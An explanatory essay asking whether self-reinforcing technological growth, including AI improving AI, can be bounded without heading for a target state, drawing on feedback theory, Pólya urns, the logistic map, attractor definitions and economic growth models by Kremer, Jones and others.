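# Whether self-reinforcing technological growth can be bounded without assuming a target state

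## How self-reinforcing growth is described

Technological growth is self-reinforcing when technology helps to produce more technology. More generally, a process is self-reinforcing when a higher level of some quantity makes that quantity grow faster. Populations can grow this way, since more parents have more children, and so does money at compound interest. People who study technology disagree about how long it can keep growing like this. The disagreement tends to turn into one about final states, such as a finished technology or a mature civilisation, because people easily assume that growth with limits must be heading for one. Whether a limit implies a final state is partly a mathematical question and partly a question about evidence.

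Computers that help to design computers are a good example because this loop already exists and its owners have published a few numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) described AlphaEvolve, a software agent that uses the company's Gemini models to search for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini depends on, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also proposed a circuit change that engineers put into an upcoming version of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and had taken two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months.

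Gemini improves the chips and training used to produce the next Gemini. This closes the loop, though a 1% saving shortens a hundred-day training run by only one day. Physics may well limit what a chip of a given size can do, but a limit alone would not determine whether successive designs converge on one best chip or keep changing below it.

### Levels, rates and loops

A quantity's level is how much of it there is. Its rate of growth is how much it gains in a given time, and its percentage growth rate is that gain as a share of the level. Suppose a computer's speed goes from 100 units to 110 in one year and to 121 in the next. The yearly gain rose from 10 units to 11, so growth is accelerating, but the percentage rate stayed at 10%. Much confusion about "accelerating" technology comes from not saying which of these two rates is rising.

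In feedback, a process's output returns as an input. A familiar example is the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even this howl rises in steps, because sound takes time to travel from the speaker to the microphone. If they are thirty metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The time one full cycle takes is the loop's generation time, which can be months or years for loops that run through AI research.

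A thermostat uses feedback to counteract change, turning the heating off when the room gets warm. For its first couple of decades, cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, dealt mostly with systems of this kind. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Magoroh Maruyama (1963) called for equal attention to loops that amplify a departure from the starting point. For example, water collects in a small crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water, until eventually a tree can root in it. Similarly, a farmer settles somewhere on a uniform plain and others follow. One opens a tool shop, a food stand goes up next door, and the village that forms attracts more farmers, eventually growing into a city. There is no geographical reason for the city's location, since any spot on the plain would have done. The city is there because the first farmer chose that spot, which Maruyama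 called the "initial kick", and the feedback loop amplified the effect of that choice.

Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart. A link is negative if more of one thing makes less of the next. A loop with an even number of negative links amplifies changes, and a loop with an odd number counteracts them. In a city, for example, more people produce more garbage, which leads to more bacteria and more disease, which reduces the population. This loop has one negative link, so it counteracts population growth. But more people also bring modernisation and better sanitation, which leads to fewer bacteria and less disease, so the population grows further. This loop has two negative links, one from sanitation to bacteria and one from disease to population. Both loops run at once, and what happens to the city depends on which is stronger.

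The relative strength of amplifying and stabilising loops can change as the quantity grows. Capital and investment form an amplifying loop, because capital makes investment possible and investment adds to capital. In Maruyama's example, income tax hardly matters while profits are small, but its effect increases as they grow and eventually stabilises the amount of capital. The self-reinforcing growth then stops, which doesn't require anyone to have set the tax with that amount in mind.

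### One equation with three regimes

A diagram of a loop shows that growth feeds on itself without showing how strongly. The usual way to put that in is a differential equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level, dA/dt is A's gain per unit of time, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the level feeds back on its own growth. If p is zero, the level has no effect on growth and A rises in a straight line. If p is above zero, the process is self-reinforcing, and doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^p, which is about 1.4 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 1, and 4 when p is 2.

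If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, A after t years is (1 + 0.05t)^2 for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for p = 2.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

When p lies between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 0.5, the rate starts at 10% and falls to 6.7% by year ten. The equation has no ceiling, though this slowing is easy to mistake for the approach to one. A reaches 100 in year 180 and a million shortly before year 20,000.

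When p is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays at 10% forever. This is exponential growth, and it reaches 100 in year 46.

When p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A grows. With p = 2, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into ten years. Year ten is the model's finite-time singularity, a date by which A has passed every finite value. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied the same arithmetic to computers in 1985, in a model that Ord retells. If AI does the research that makes computers faster, every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the singularity arrives at the end of year four.

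Some economists reject models in which a quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* discusses one such argument, by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen. They hold that in a plausible account, knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date in the future or start from nothing at a finite date in the past. The first condition excludes every p above 1, and the second excludes every p below 1. In the worked example with p = 0.5, for instance, A is zero twenty years before the start. The two conditions together allow only p = 1, which is exponential growth.

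Sandberg objects that a very simplified model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists read them as marking where the theory stops applying. Ord takes a similar view, and is not sure that anyone who works on these models expects the infinity to happen.

If a curve with p = 2 fits some history well, its singularity seems to show only that a different equation has to take over before the critical date. The fit does not show which equation. Growth might drop back to an exponential, flatten out or collapse, and only flattening out would involve a ceiling that the process approaches and stays near.

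### What the quantity stands for

The variable A can stand for population, economic output, knowledge, or the efficiency with which computers do a task. The equation is the same in each case, but the evidence and the likely limits differ. Knowledge, unlike population, has no agreed unit, so someone has to choose a scale before measuring how fast it grows.

The choice of measure can change the growth regime. Observers often remark that chess programs' Elo ratings improve along a straight line. Ord notes that an Elo rating is a logarithm, so a steady gain in Elo points is the same progress as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. Taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity, though, because when a quantity passes every finite value by some date, its logarithm does too.

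Other changes of scale do remove it, and these matter more for discussing limits. Another of Ord's examples measures how long a system runs between failures. A system might fail once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000 after some improvement, then once in 10,000. The number of tasks per failure has no ceiling and could even reach infinity at a finite date, but the same system's success rate, which rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, can never exceed 100%. A claim that technology is or isn't bounded therefore means little unless the quantity is specified.

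Ord observes that A stands for computing efficiency in several recent models of AI improving AI, so a rise in A gives more AI workers for the same hardware. He calls the result a labour explosion, because the individual workers in these models don't become any cleverer. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time is an efficiency gain in this sense.

### The intelligence explosion and its relatives

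The best-known argument for a technological loop comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow.

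Good described a feedback loop but did not establish how strong it would be. Each machine may be better at design than the one before, but each further improvement may also be harder to find, and he did not establish which effect is larger. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) made the central issue how much further improvement a given improvement leads to. He introduced it with the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. The neutron level in a reactor depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. Each time Enrico Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod by a few inches, the neutron level rose and then levelled off at a new steady value. When they drew it out another twelve inches, the average went just above one, to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every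 two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later. That is time for fourteen doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

Yudkowsky sketched three corresponding futures for AI. In the "fizzle", self-improvement gets so much harder as machines get better that progress soon peters out. In the "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially. In the "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly enough to far exceed human growth rates. He also distinguished Good's thesis from the more general idea that economic growth will speed up. An economy can double every few months because it has a great many workers of ordinary ability, so a model of such an economy need not include anything smarter than a person.

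People use the word "singularity" for all of this and more. Sandberg's 2010 survey lists nine meanings. One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any of the writers he covers find plausible. Another is the point where growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow. The models vary just as widely. In some, machine ability rises in a straight line, and the only notable event is when it passes the human level. In a model by Rein Taagepera, population, technology and resources interact, and population may level off and then decline, or keep growing ever faster, depending on whether resources run out first. Robin Hanson fitted the history of world output with a few exponential eras, each much faster than the one before.

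Sandberg's firmest conclusion is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. The equation gives the same result, though the effect can take a long time to appear. With A starting at 1 and k = 0.1 as before, raising p from 1 (exponential growth) to 1.1 increases A at year 50 from 148 to 1,024 and produces a singularity in year 100. But at year 10, A is only 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential, and with p = 1.01 the singularity doesn't come until year 1,000. Sandberg also found a notable lack of models of Good's own scenario, in which the machines become more intelligent. Ord, writing sixteen years later, still counts this as a gap.

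### Three questions that get confused

Arguments about where technological growth leads often conflate whether it has a limit, whether it tends toward a particular state, and whether it is directed at a goal.

A limit is only a value that the process does not exceed, so a process can have a limit without ever settling. Maruyama noted that a counteracting loop with a time lag may make a quantity swing up and down instead. For example, a population could swing forever between one million and two million.

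Saying that a process tends somewhere makes the further claim that it approaches a particular state or pattern from many different starting points. Fermi's reactor did this before the last pull on the rod, when the neutron level rose to a steady value that depended on the rod's position. The location of the city on the plain depended on where it started, since a different first farmer would have put it somewhere else.

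A process is aimed when something in it compares the present state with a desired one and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Nothing in the cracking rock does that. Technology is harder to classify because the people developing it have aims. The engineers at Google wanted a faster matrix multiplication and a circuit that still gave the right answers, and they checked for both. But each of those aims concerns the next step, and repeatedly trying to make the next machine faster does not specify a final machine. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

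## The difference between a boundary, an attractor and a target

A dynamical system is anything that changes over time according to a rule. Its state consists of all the quantities that determine what it does next. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, the state is the level A. A pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, because a pendulum at its lowest point may be swinging either way. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and a path is the succession of states it goes through from a given start.

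A boundary is the edge of a set of states that the process never leaves. A ceiling is a boundary on the level of a quantity, and a speed limit is a boundary on how fast the quantity can grow, which need not limit its level. A boundary doesn't have to be tight. A share that never exceeds 1 also never exceeds 2, so a quantity with one ceiling has infinitely many.

A path's limit set contains the states that the path keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long one waits. In *Notes on the Poincaré–Bendixson Theorem*, Luk defines a state x as belonging to the limit set if the path's position converges on x along a sequence of times that increase without bound. A path that settles has a single state as its limit set, and a path that repeats has its whole cycle. Luk also describes a pair of equations whose paths spiral outwards towards the edges of a square. A path that started at a corner would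 stay there, but the spiralling paths never settle at one, and their limit set is the square's entire outline. Exponential growth has an empty limit set, because A grows past every value and never returns.

An attractor is a state or set of states that paths from many different starting points approach. Mathematicians have disagreed about the exact definition. In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) reviewed existing definitions and proposed a more permissive one. He defined an attractor as a closed set (one that includes its own edge) that a randomly chosen starting point has some chance of leading to. No smaller closed set may attract essentially the same starting points. Most earlier definitions also required that paths starting near the attractor stay near it. Milnor dropped this requirement, partly because it left many systems with no attractor.

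A target is a state that some mechanism steers the process towards, correcting departures from it. The definitions of a boundary and an attractor describe only where paths go and don't require such a mechanism.

### From a limit to a target in three steps

The idea that limits presuppose a target can be written as a short argument:

1. Anyone who writes a bounded model of growth has to specify a boundary.
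2. A bounded process tends to its boundary.
3. Whatever a process tends to is its target.

It would follow that anyone who thinks technological growth has limits has already assumed a target for it.

The philosopher Nick Land, a leading figure in accelerationism, gives this worry its most persuasive form, although he doesn't set it out in these steps. Accelerationism sides with the disruptive tendencies of capitalism and technology. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land contrasts two kinds of circuit. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat or the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, "functions to keep some state of a system in the same place". It corrects drift and so keeps the system within a limited range. Positive feedback, which he finds between commerce and industry, is a kind of escape and "grows in order to grow". He groups all equilibrium models of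 complex systems with the governor.

If that is right, only something like a governor can limit self-reinforcing growth, and a governor has a set speed. A theorist who adds a ceiling to a growth model has then given it a set point, perhaps without noticing. Land's essay "Teleoplexy", which Mackay and Avanessian published in *#ACCELERATE#* in 2014, presents a starker choice. Land writes that feedback processes include "only explosions and traps" and that explosions can hardly ever last. If so, nearly every self-reinforcing process would have to end in a trap.

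The argument still fails, because a bounded process need not tend to its boundary, and a process can tend to a state that nothing steers it towards. So self-reinforcing growth can, in principle, have limits without a target.

### Bounded processes that do not head for their boundary

No human being has ever been three metres tall, so three metres is a ceiling on human height, but no child's growth tends towards it. Choosing a lower ceiling would not fix the argument, because simple models show that a process need not tend even to the tightest boundary that holds.

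In 1923 Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya described an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. Pólya used the model for the spread of infectious disease, among other things. The process is self-reinforcing because the more red balls there are, the faster red balls accumulate. The red share can come as close as you like to 0 or 1 but can never go beyond them.

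According to the main theorem about this urn, stated in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the red share settles with probability one at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The possible shares are already equally likely after each of the first two draws. After one draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, or the reverse, each with probability 1/2. After two draws, it holds three red and one blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, one red and three blue with probability 1/3, and two of each with the remaining 1/3.

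The same holds after any number of draws n. Each sequence with k red draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k, so all n + 1 possible counts of red draws are equally likely.

The red share has no tendency to move in either direction. With two red balls and one blue, the next draw raises the share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3. The average of these outcomes is 2/3, the same as the current share, and the same balance holds at every share. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and a standard theorem guarantees that a martingale that stays within bounds settles down. The boundary therefore guarantees that the share settles, but doesn't determine where.

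A small change to the rule gives the urn a preferred state. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and some of the other colour. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The red share still tends to exactly one half with probability one, although many people expect early luck to decide this case too. If the urn is 90% red, for example, the next draw adds balls that are on average 89.92% red. This pull towards one half is very weak, but it continues as long as the shares are unequal. The two urns have the same boundaries, so the boundaries can't determine whether there is a preferred state. The share doesn't tend to 0 or 1 in either urn.

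Chance plays a large part in both urns, and one might expect a process without chance to head somewhere definite. The logistic map has no chance in it. It is a rule for a quantity x, such as a population measured as a fraction of some maximum:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

When x is small, 1 − x is close to 1, so x is multiplied by roughly r at each step. As x rises, the factor 1 − x shrinks and slows growth. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the next x is never more than r/4. For any r up to 4, a path that starts between 0 and 1 therefore stays there. The table shows x over time from a start of 0.1 for three values of r.

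| Step | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 | r = 3.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.288 | 0.351 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.656 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.722 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.642 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.969 |
| Long run | 0.643 | 0.513 and 0.799 in turn | no repeating pattern |

With r = 2.8, x peaks at 0.698 on the third step and eventually settles at 0.643, so even the lowest ceiling on this path is not where it ends up. With r = 3.2, x ends up alternating between two values. With r = 3.9, x is what mathematicians call chaotic. It keeps wandering between about 0.095 and 0.975, and small differences at the start soon become large ones. A path that starts at 0.101 instead of 0.100 is at 0.304 instead of 0.271 on step five, and at 0.497 instead of 0.969 on step ten.

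Milnor studied the same family of rules in another notation. He describes a change from stable cycles to chaos, which occurs at about r = 3.57 in the notation used here, though stable cycles reappear in some ranges above that. In his example corresponding to r = 4, the path from almost every starting value keeps coming arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1. The attractor is therefore the whole permitted range, so saying that the process tends to its attractor means only that it stays within its bounds.

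Some self-reinforcing processes do end up at their boundary. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose one at a time in random order. The technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If a buyer's natural preference is worth ten points and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one point, everyone follows their natural preference while neither technology leads by more than ten adoptions. During this period, each purchase is equally likely to go to A or B. Once A leads by eleven, even the buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, which lengthens the lead, so nobody buys B again. With these numbers, one technology locks in the market after 121 purchases on average, and A and B are equally likely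 to win.

A's share of all purchases then tends to 1 or to 0, so it does approach the boundary. Only the order in which the early buyers happened to arrive determines which of these two states the market reaches. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate the odds but couldn't predict the winner, which isn't necessarily the better technology.

The outcome also depends on how returns change with use. Some technologies become less attractive the more they are used, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. When one such technology falls far enough behind the other, buyers of both kinds choose it, and the market ends up evenly split. Arthur notes a further exception, which is that two technologies with increasing returns may go on sharing the market if they eventually stop improving with use.

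History offers some support for the model, though it is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Arthur argues that petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car's engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, but he advises caution about such engineering claims. Clocks are a clearer example, because there is no reason to think that clockwise was the better choice. The hands of some early clocks, including a fifteenth-century one in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise, but this convention died out after about 1550. These examples concern which of several technologies people use, so they don't settle whether technology as a whole has a ceiling. They do show that self-reinforcing growth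 can reach a state no one chose in advance.

### Approaching a state without aiming at it

Friedman's urn tends to an even split. Whether that split is its target depends on what having a target involves. The classic account is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, considers the essay central to the founding of cybernetics.

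On this account, a thing pursues a goal when signals from the goal guide it to reduce the error, which is the difference between its present state and the goal. A target-seeking torpedo does this. People design clocks for a purpose, and clocks run in an orderly way, but a clock does not pursue a goal because its movement is not directed at any final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that positive feedback adds to the input signal without correcting it, so a self-reinforcing loop by itself has no goal in their sense.

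A thermostat's setting is a goal in this sense. A wall around a field has no goal, because it only stops a sheep that wanders to the edge. It doesn't measure where the sheep is or steer it anywhere, and the sheep may spend the whole day in the middle. Turning the thermostat up by two degrees makes the room two degrees warmer, but if you move the wall back by two metres, the sheep may carry on grazing where it was.

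Friedman's urn is harder to classify than a wall because its red share drifts back towards one half after any disturbance, which an observer could describe as the correction of an error. The 1943 essay leaves some room for that description, since it defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and it admits that the phrase is vague. Its stricter test is whether an error controls the behaviour. The urn fails this test because nothing in it registers the red share or represents an even split. The pull towards one half results only from the rule for adding balls.

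Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of "negative feedback". Rosenblueth and colleagues used the phrase for an error measured against a goal, so it requires a goal by definition. Maruyama used it more widely, for any loop that counteracts change, such as the one that links a city's population to garbage and disease. That loop may hold the population near a level that nobody chose. Negative feedback in Maruyama's sense can therefore produce an attractor without a target. If someone finds a stabilising loop of this kind in a model of technological growth and concludes that the growth has a goal, they have switched from one meaning to the other.

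A process can also have a target and fail to approach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but reacts too strongly. It overshoots, corrects, overshoots further in the other direction, and misses the light. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills, even though the patient is correcting toward a clear goal.

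Targets can move, too. In another of the essay's examples, a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Work on faster chips is purposeful in the same way, but each success moves its target further away.

A steam engine's governor combines a boundary, an attractor and a target. It keeps the speed within a range and brings it back from above and below by responding to departures from a set speed. Land is right about governors, but his contrast suggests that these properties always occur together. Pólya's urn and the logistic map at r = 3.9 both stay within their bounds without a governor.

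Land drew a finer distinction in his 1992 essay "Circuitries", reprinted by Mackay and Avanessian. It separates circuits that stabilise, runaway circuits that soon burn out, and runaway circuits that last because they keep redesigning themselves. He complained that Wiener's cybernetics treated both kinds of runaway as unsustainable growth in quantity. Ireland (2017), in an essay on Land's thought, explains that lasting runaway involves changes in kind that measurements of quantity can't capture. If so, limiting a quantity such as energy use would not be enough to end the runaway, because the circuits could keep redesigning themselves within the limit. Land's theory therefore seems to allow for growth that has limits but no target.

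### What a bound does imply

The argument from limits to targets contains a true claim. Suppose a fixed, finite list of quantities describes a process, its laws never change, and its path stays within bounds forever. Then the path has a non-empty limit set, which means it keeps coming arbitrarily close to at least one state.

The bound alone guarantees that the limit set is not empty. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1 and we read its value once a year forever, we get infinitely many readings. When we cut the interval in half, at least one half must contain infinitely many of them. We keep that half, cut it in half again, and continue in the same way. The intervals shrink towards a single point, and the path keeps returning to every neighbourhood of that point, however small, so the point belongs to the limit set. With three quantities, the same proof cuts a box into eight smaller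 boxes at each step.

The proof shows only that the path keeps returning to something, which might be one state, several, or every state within the bounds. It does not identify the point. Each cut keeps a half that holds infinitely many readings, but the proof gives no way to tell which half that is, and sometimes both qualify. It applies equally to logistic maps that settle, alternate or never repeat.

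*Note on omega limit sets* (2025), mathematical notes from Ohio State University, proves that when the laws are fixed and smooth enough and time runs continuously, the limit set of a confined path is in one piece. This set is also invariant, meaning that a path starting inside it stays inside it. If the laws change over time, a bounded path still has a non-empty limit set, but the set need not be invariant. If the path isn't confined, its limit set may not be in one piece. The notes give the example of a path in the plane that swings further out on every lap and has a limit set made of two separate pieces.

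Under Milnor's permissive definition, a bound guarantees an attractor. He shows that when a continuous rule maps a closed and bounded region of positive size into itself, the region contains at least one attractor. But the attractor may be the entire region. For example, if each step turns a circle by an irrational fraction of a full turn, every path eventually comes close to every point on the circle, and the whole circle is the attractor. Knowing that a bounded process has an attractor may therefore give no information about where the process is going.

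How much we can infer from a bound depends largely on how many quantities the process has. In a smooth process with only one, a bounded path must approach a state of rest, because the quantity can only move in one direction. If it is rising when it passes a certain value, the same law makes it rise whenever it has that value, so it can never come back down through it. (The logistic map can avoid this because it moves in jumps.) The best-known growth curves come from equations with one quantity, which is probably why inferring a destination from a ceiling seems so natural. Even with one quantity, the state of rest may lie well below the specified ceiling, and nothing needs to be steering the process towards it.

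Luk proves that with two quantities, a bounded limit set either contains a state of rest or is a cycle. This is not true with three or more quantities, where smooth processes can be chaotic too.

The guarantee no longer holds when the list of quantities is infinite. Suppose a process raises the first quantity from 0 to 1, then lowers it back to 0 while raising the second to 1, and continues down the list in the same way forever. The process stays bounded, because no quantity ever exceeds 1. But each step ends in a state equally far from the end states of all earlier steps, and the process never returns to the neighbourhood of any of them, so its limit set is empty. This matters for technology if, as some writers hold, invention keeps adding new kinds of things to the list.

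## Growth models with no ceiling

Growth models without a ceiling can still have attractors. When a quantity grows past every value, its level doesn't approach any state, but in most of these models something else settles, such as the growth rate or the ratio between two quantities that both keep growing. Several of these models also contain a state of collapse that attracts every path starting too low.

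### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled a loop in which people produce ideas and ideas support people. Inventing a plough costs the same whether a thousand people go on to use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Kremer therefore made the growth rate of technology, A, proportional to population, N:

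dA/dt = gNA

Here g is research productivity per person. The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below. Kremer's generous estimate of land's share of output was about a third. At that share, a doubling of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same income, and population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. This gives dN/dt = 3gN², the earlier equation with p = 2, so population reaches a singularity.

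This explosive loop contains a stabilising one. If invention stopped, population would settle at the number existing technology could feed, and would return to it after a plague or a run of good harvests. Each invention raises that number, and a larger population raises it faster. Over a few generations the population might seem to have reached its ceiling, but over a few thousand years the ceiling would rise.

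Kremer's simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly. In his fuller version, population adjusts over time, and its growth rate depends on income. As poor people get richer, their death rate falls and population grows faster. Above some income, population growth slows again, because time spent raising children costs parents more in lost wages and people spend longer in education.

Kremer then traced how population and income change from every starting combination. If income starts high for the size of the population, population outgrows technology and income falls. If income starts very low, population shrinks and income recovers. Every path ends up in the same region, where income and population rise together, and stays there. Income and population never settle at fixed levels, because the region extends without limit towards higher incomes.

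Income in that region eventually passes the level at which population growth is fastest, and population growth then slows. Population could level off while technology kept growing at a constant rate, or both could keep growing, depending on how many children very rich people have. A slowdown in population growth is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling, because in Kremer's model it happens when people have become rich, not when technology stops growing.

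The fuller version also has no singularity. Human reproduction sets a maximum rate of population growth, so population can grow no faster than exponentially. Technology driven by an exponentially growing population can grow extremely fast, but it has a finite value at every date.

### When ideas get harder to find

If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of people doing research, rich countries should have grown faster and faster as they hired more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this. Ord writes Jones's alternative as:

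dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the equation becomes the earlier one with p = 0.5, so technology grows forever at a falling percentage rate.

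Now suppose the number of researchers, L, grows at a steady rate n. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is δL^λ/A^β. The numerator grows at the rate λn, and the denominator grows at β times the growth rate of technology. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so technology's growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than λn/β, its growth speeds up. The growth rate therefore tends to λn/β from any starting point.

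In Jones's model, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and a research force growing at n = 1% a year, technology's growth rate r tends to 2% a year. Half of any small gap between r and 2% takes about seventy years to close. The equation for r is dr/dt = r(λn − βr), which has the same form as the standard equation for an animal population with limited food. The growth rate has an attractor even though the model doesn't include 2% as a target, and the level of technology has no ceiling.

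Jones's long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which he took as given. In Kremer's model, technology also drives population, and growth is explosive. Even in his extreme case, where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate rises in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is population. Growth can therefore still be explosive when ideas get harder to find, if new ideas increase the number of people looking for them by enough.

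Richer people now tend to have fewer children, which weakens this loop. AI could replace it with one that doesn't depend on births. Ord describes a version from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), in which AI does research as well as people do and A measures its computing efficiency. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of hardware, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

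dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Even with fixed hardware, this model has a singularity if λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio measures the returns to research, meaning how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This correspondence is exact when research input grows at a steady rate. Whether returns exceed 1 is an empirical question.

Davidson and his co-authors study feedback across networks of innovation, and an example with two technologies shows why the network matters. Suppose AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip speed, and in each field λ is 1 and β is 1.5, so returns are only 2/3. If software improves while chips stay the same, the equation is the familiar one with p = 0.5. With k = 0.1, software efficiency rises from 1 to 2.25 in ten years. If both improve together from the same start, each follows dA/dt = 0.1A^1.5, reaches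 4 in year ten and hits the singularity in year twenty. When technologies multiply each other in this way, their returns add, and 2/3 + 2/3 is more than 1, so looking at one field at a time would miss the explosion. The example assumes that a better chip design becomes a working chip immediately.

### Stable states and thresholds

A model that allows explosive growth usually allows other outcomes too. In *Growth Dynamics and Returns to Scale* (2001), Antinolfi, Keister and Shell worked out how an economy's attractors change with its returns to scale. Their model economy accumulates physical capital and technology, and the government funds the technology by taxing wages. Returns are constant if doubling both technology and capital doubles output, decreasing if output less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles.

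When technology wears out completely each period, the whole model reduces to one rule for capital, k:

next k = a × k^m

Here m is the degree of returns, and a depends mainly on saving and taxes. The table shows two economies with a = 2, one starting with 0.4 units of capital and the other with 0.6.

| Period | m = 0.5, from 0.4 | m = 0.5, from 0.6 | m = 1, from 0.4 | m = 1, from 0.6 | m = 2, from 0.4 | m = 2, from 0.6 |
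| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.20 | 4.80 | 0.08 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 3.46 | 3.55 | 6.40 | 9.60 | 0.01 | 9.24 |
| 5 | 3.72 | 3.77 | 12.80 | 19.20 | 0.0004 | 171 |

With decreasing returns, both economies approach 4, as would one that started with a thousand units. With constant returns, both double every period. In the full model, the ratio of technology to capital has an attractor, a fixed value at which it settles, but the economy's size has none because technology and capital both keep growing.

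With increasing returns there is again a steady state, at 0.5, but it is unstable. An economy that starts slightly above it grows without limit, while one that starts slightly below it shrinks to zero, the only stable steady state. Economists call this second outcome a poverty trap.

Antinolfi and colleagues describe constant returns as a bifurcation point, a value at which the pattern of attractors changes. The steady state is a^(1/(1−m)). With a still at 2, it is 4 when m is 0.5, 1,024 when m is 0.9, and about 10^30 when m is 0.99. It goes to infinity as m approaches 1, then reappears near zero as the unstable threshold when m is just above 1. If a is less than 1, it instead goes to zero and reappears from infinity. The economist Robert Solow had criticised growth theories built on exactly constant returns because the slightest deviation ruins them, and this analysis explains mathematically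 why that happens.

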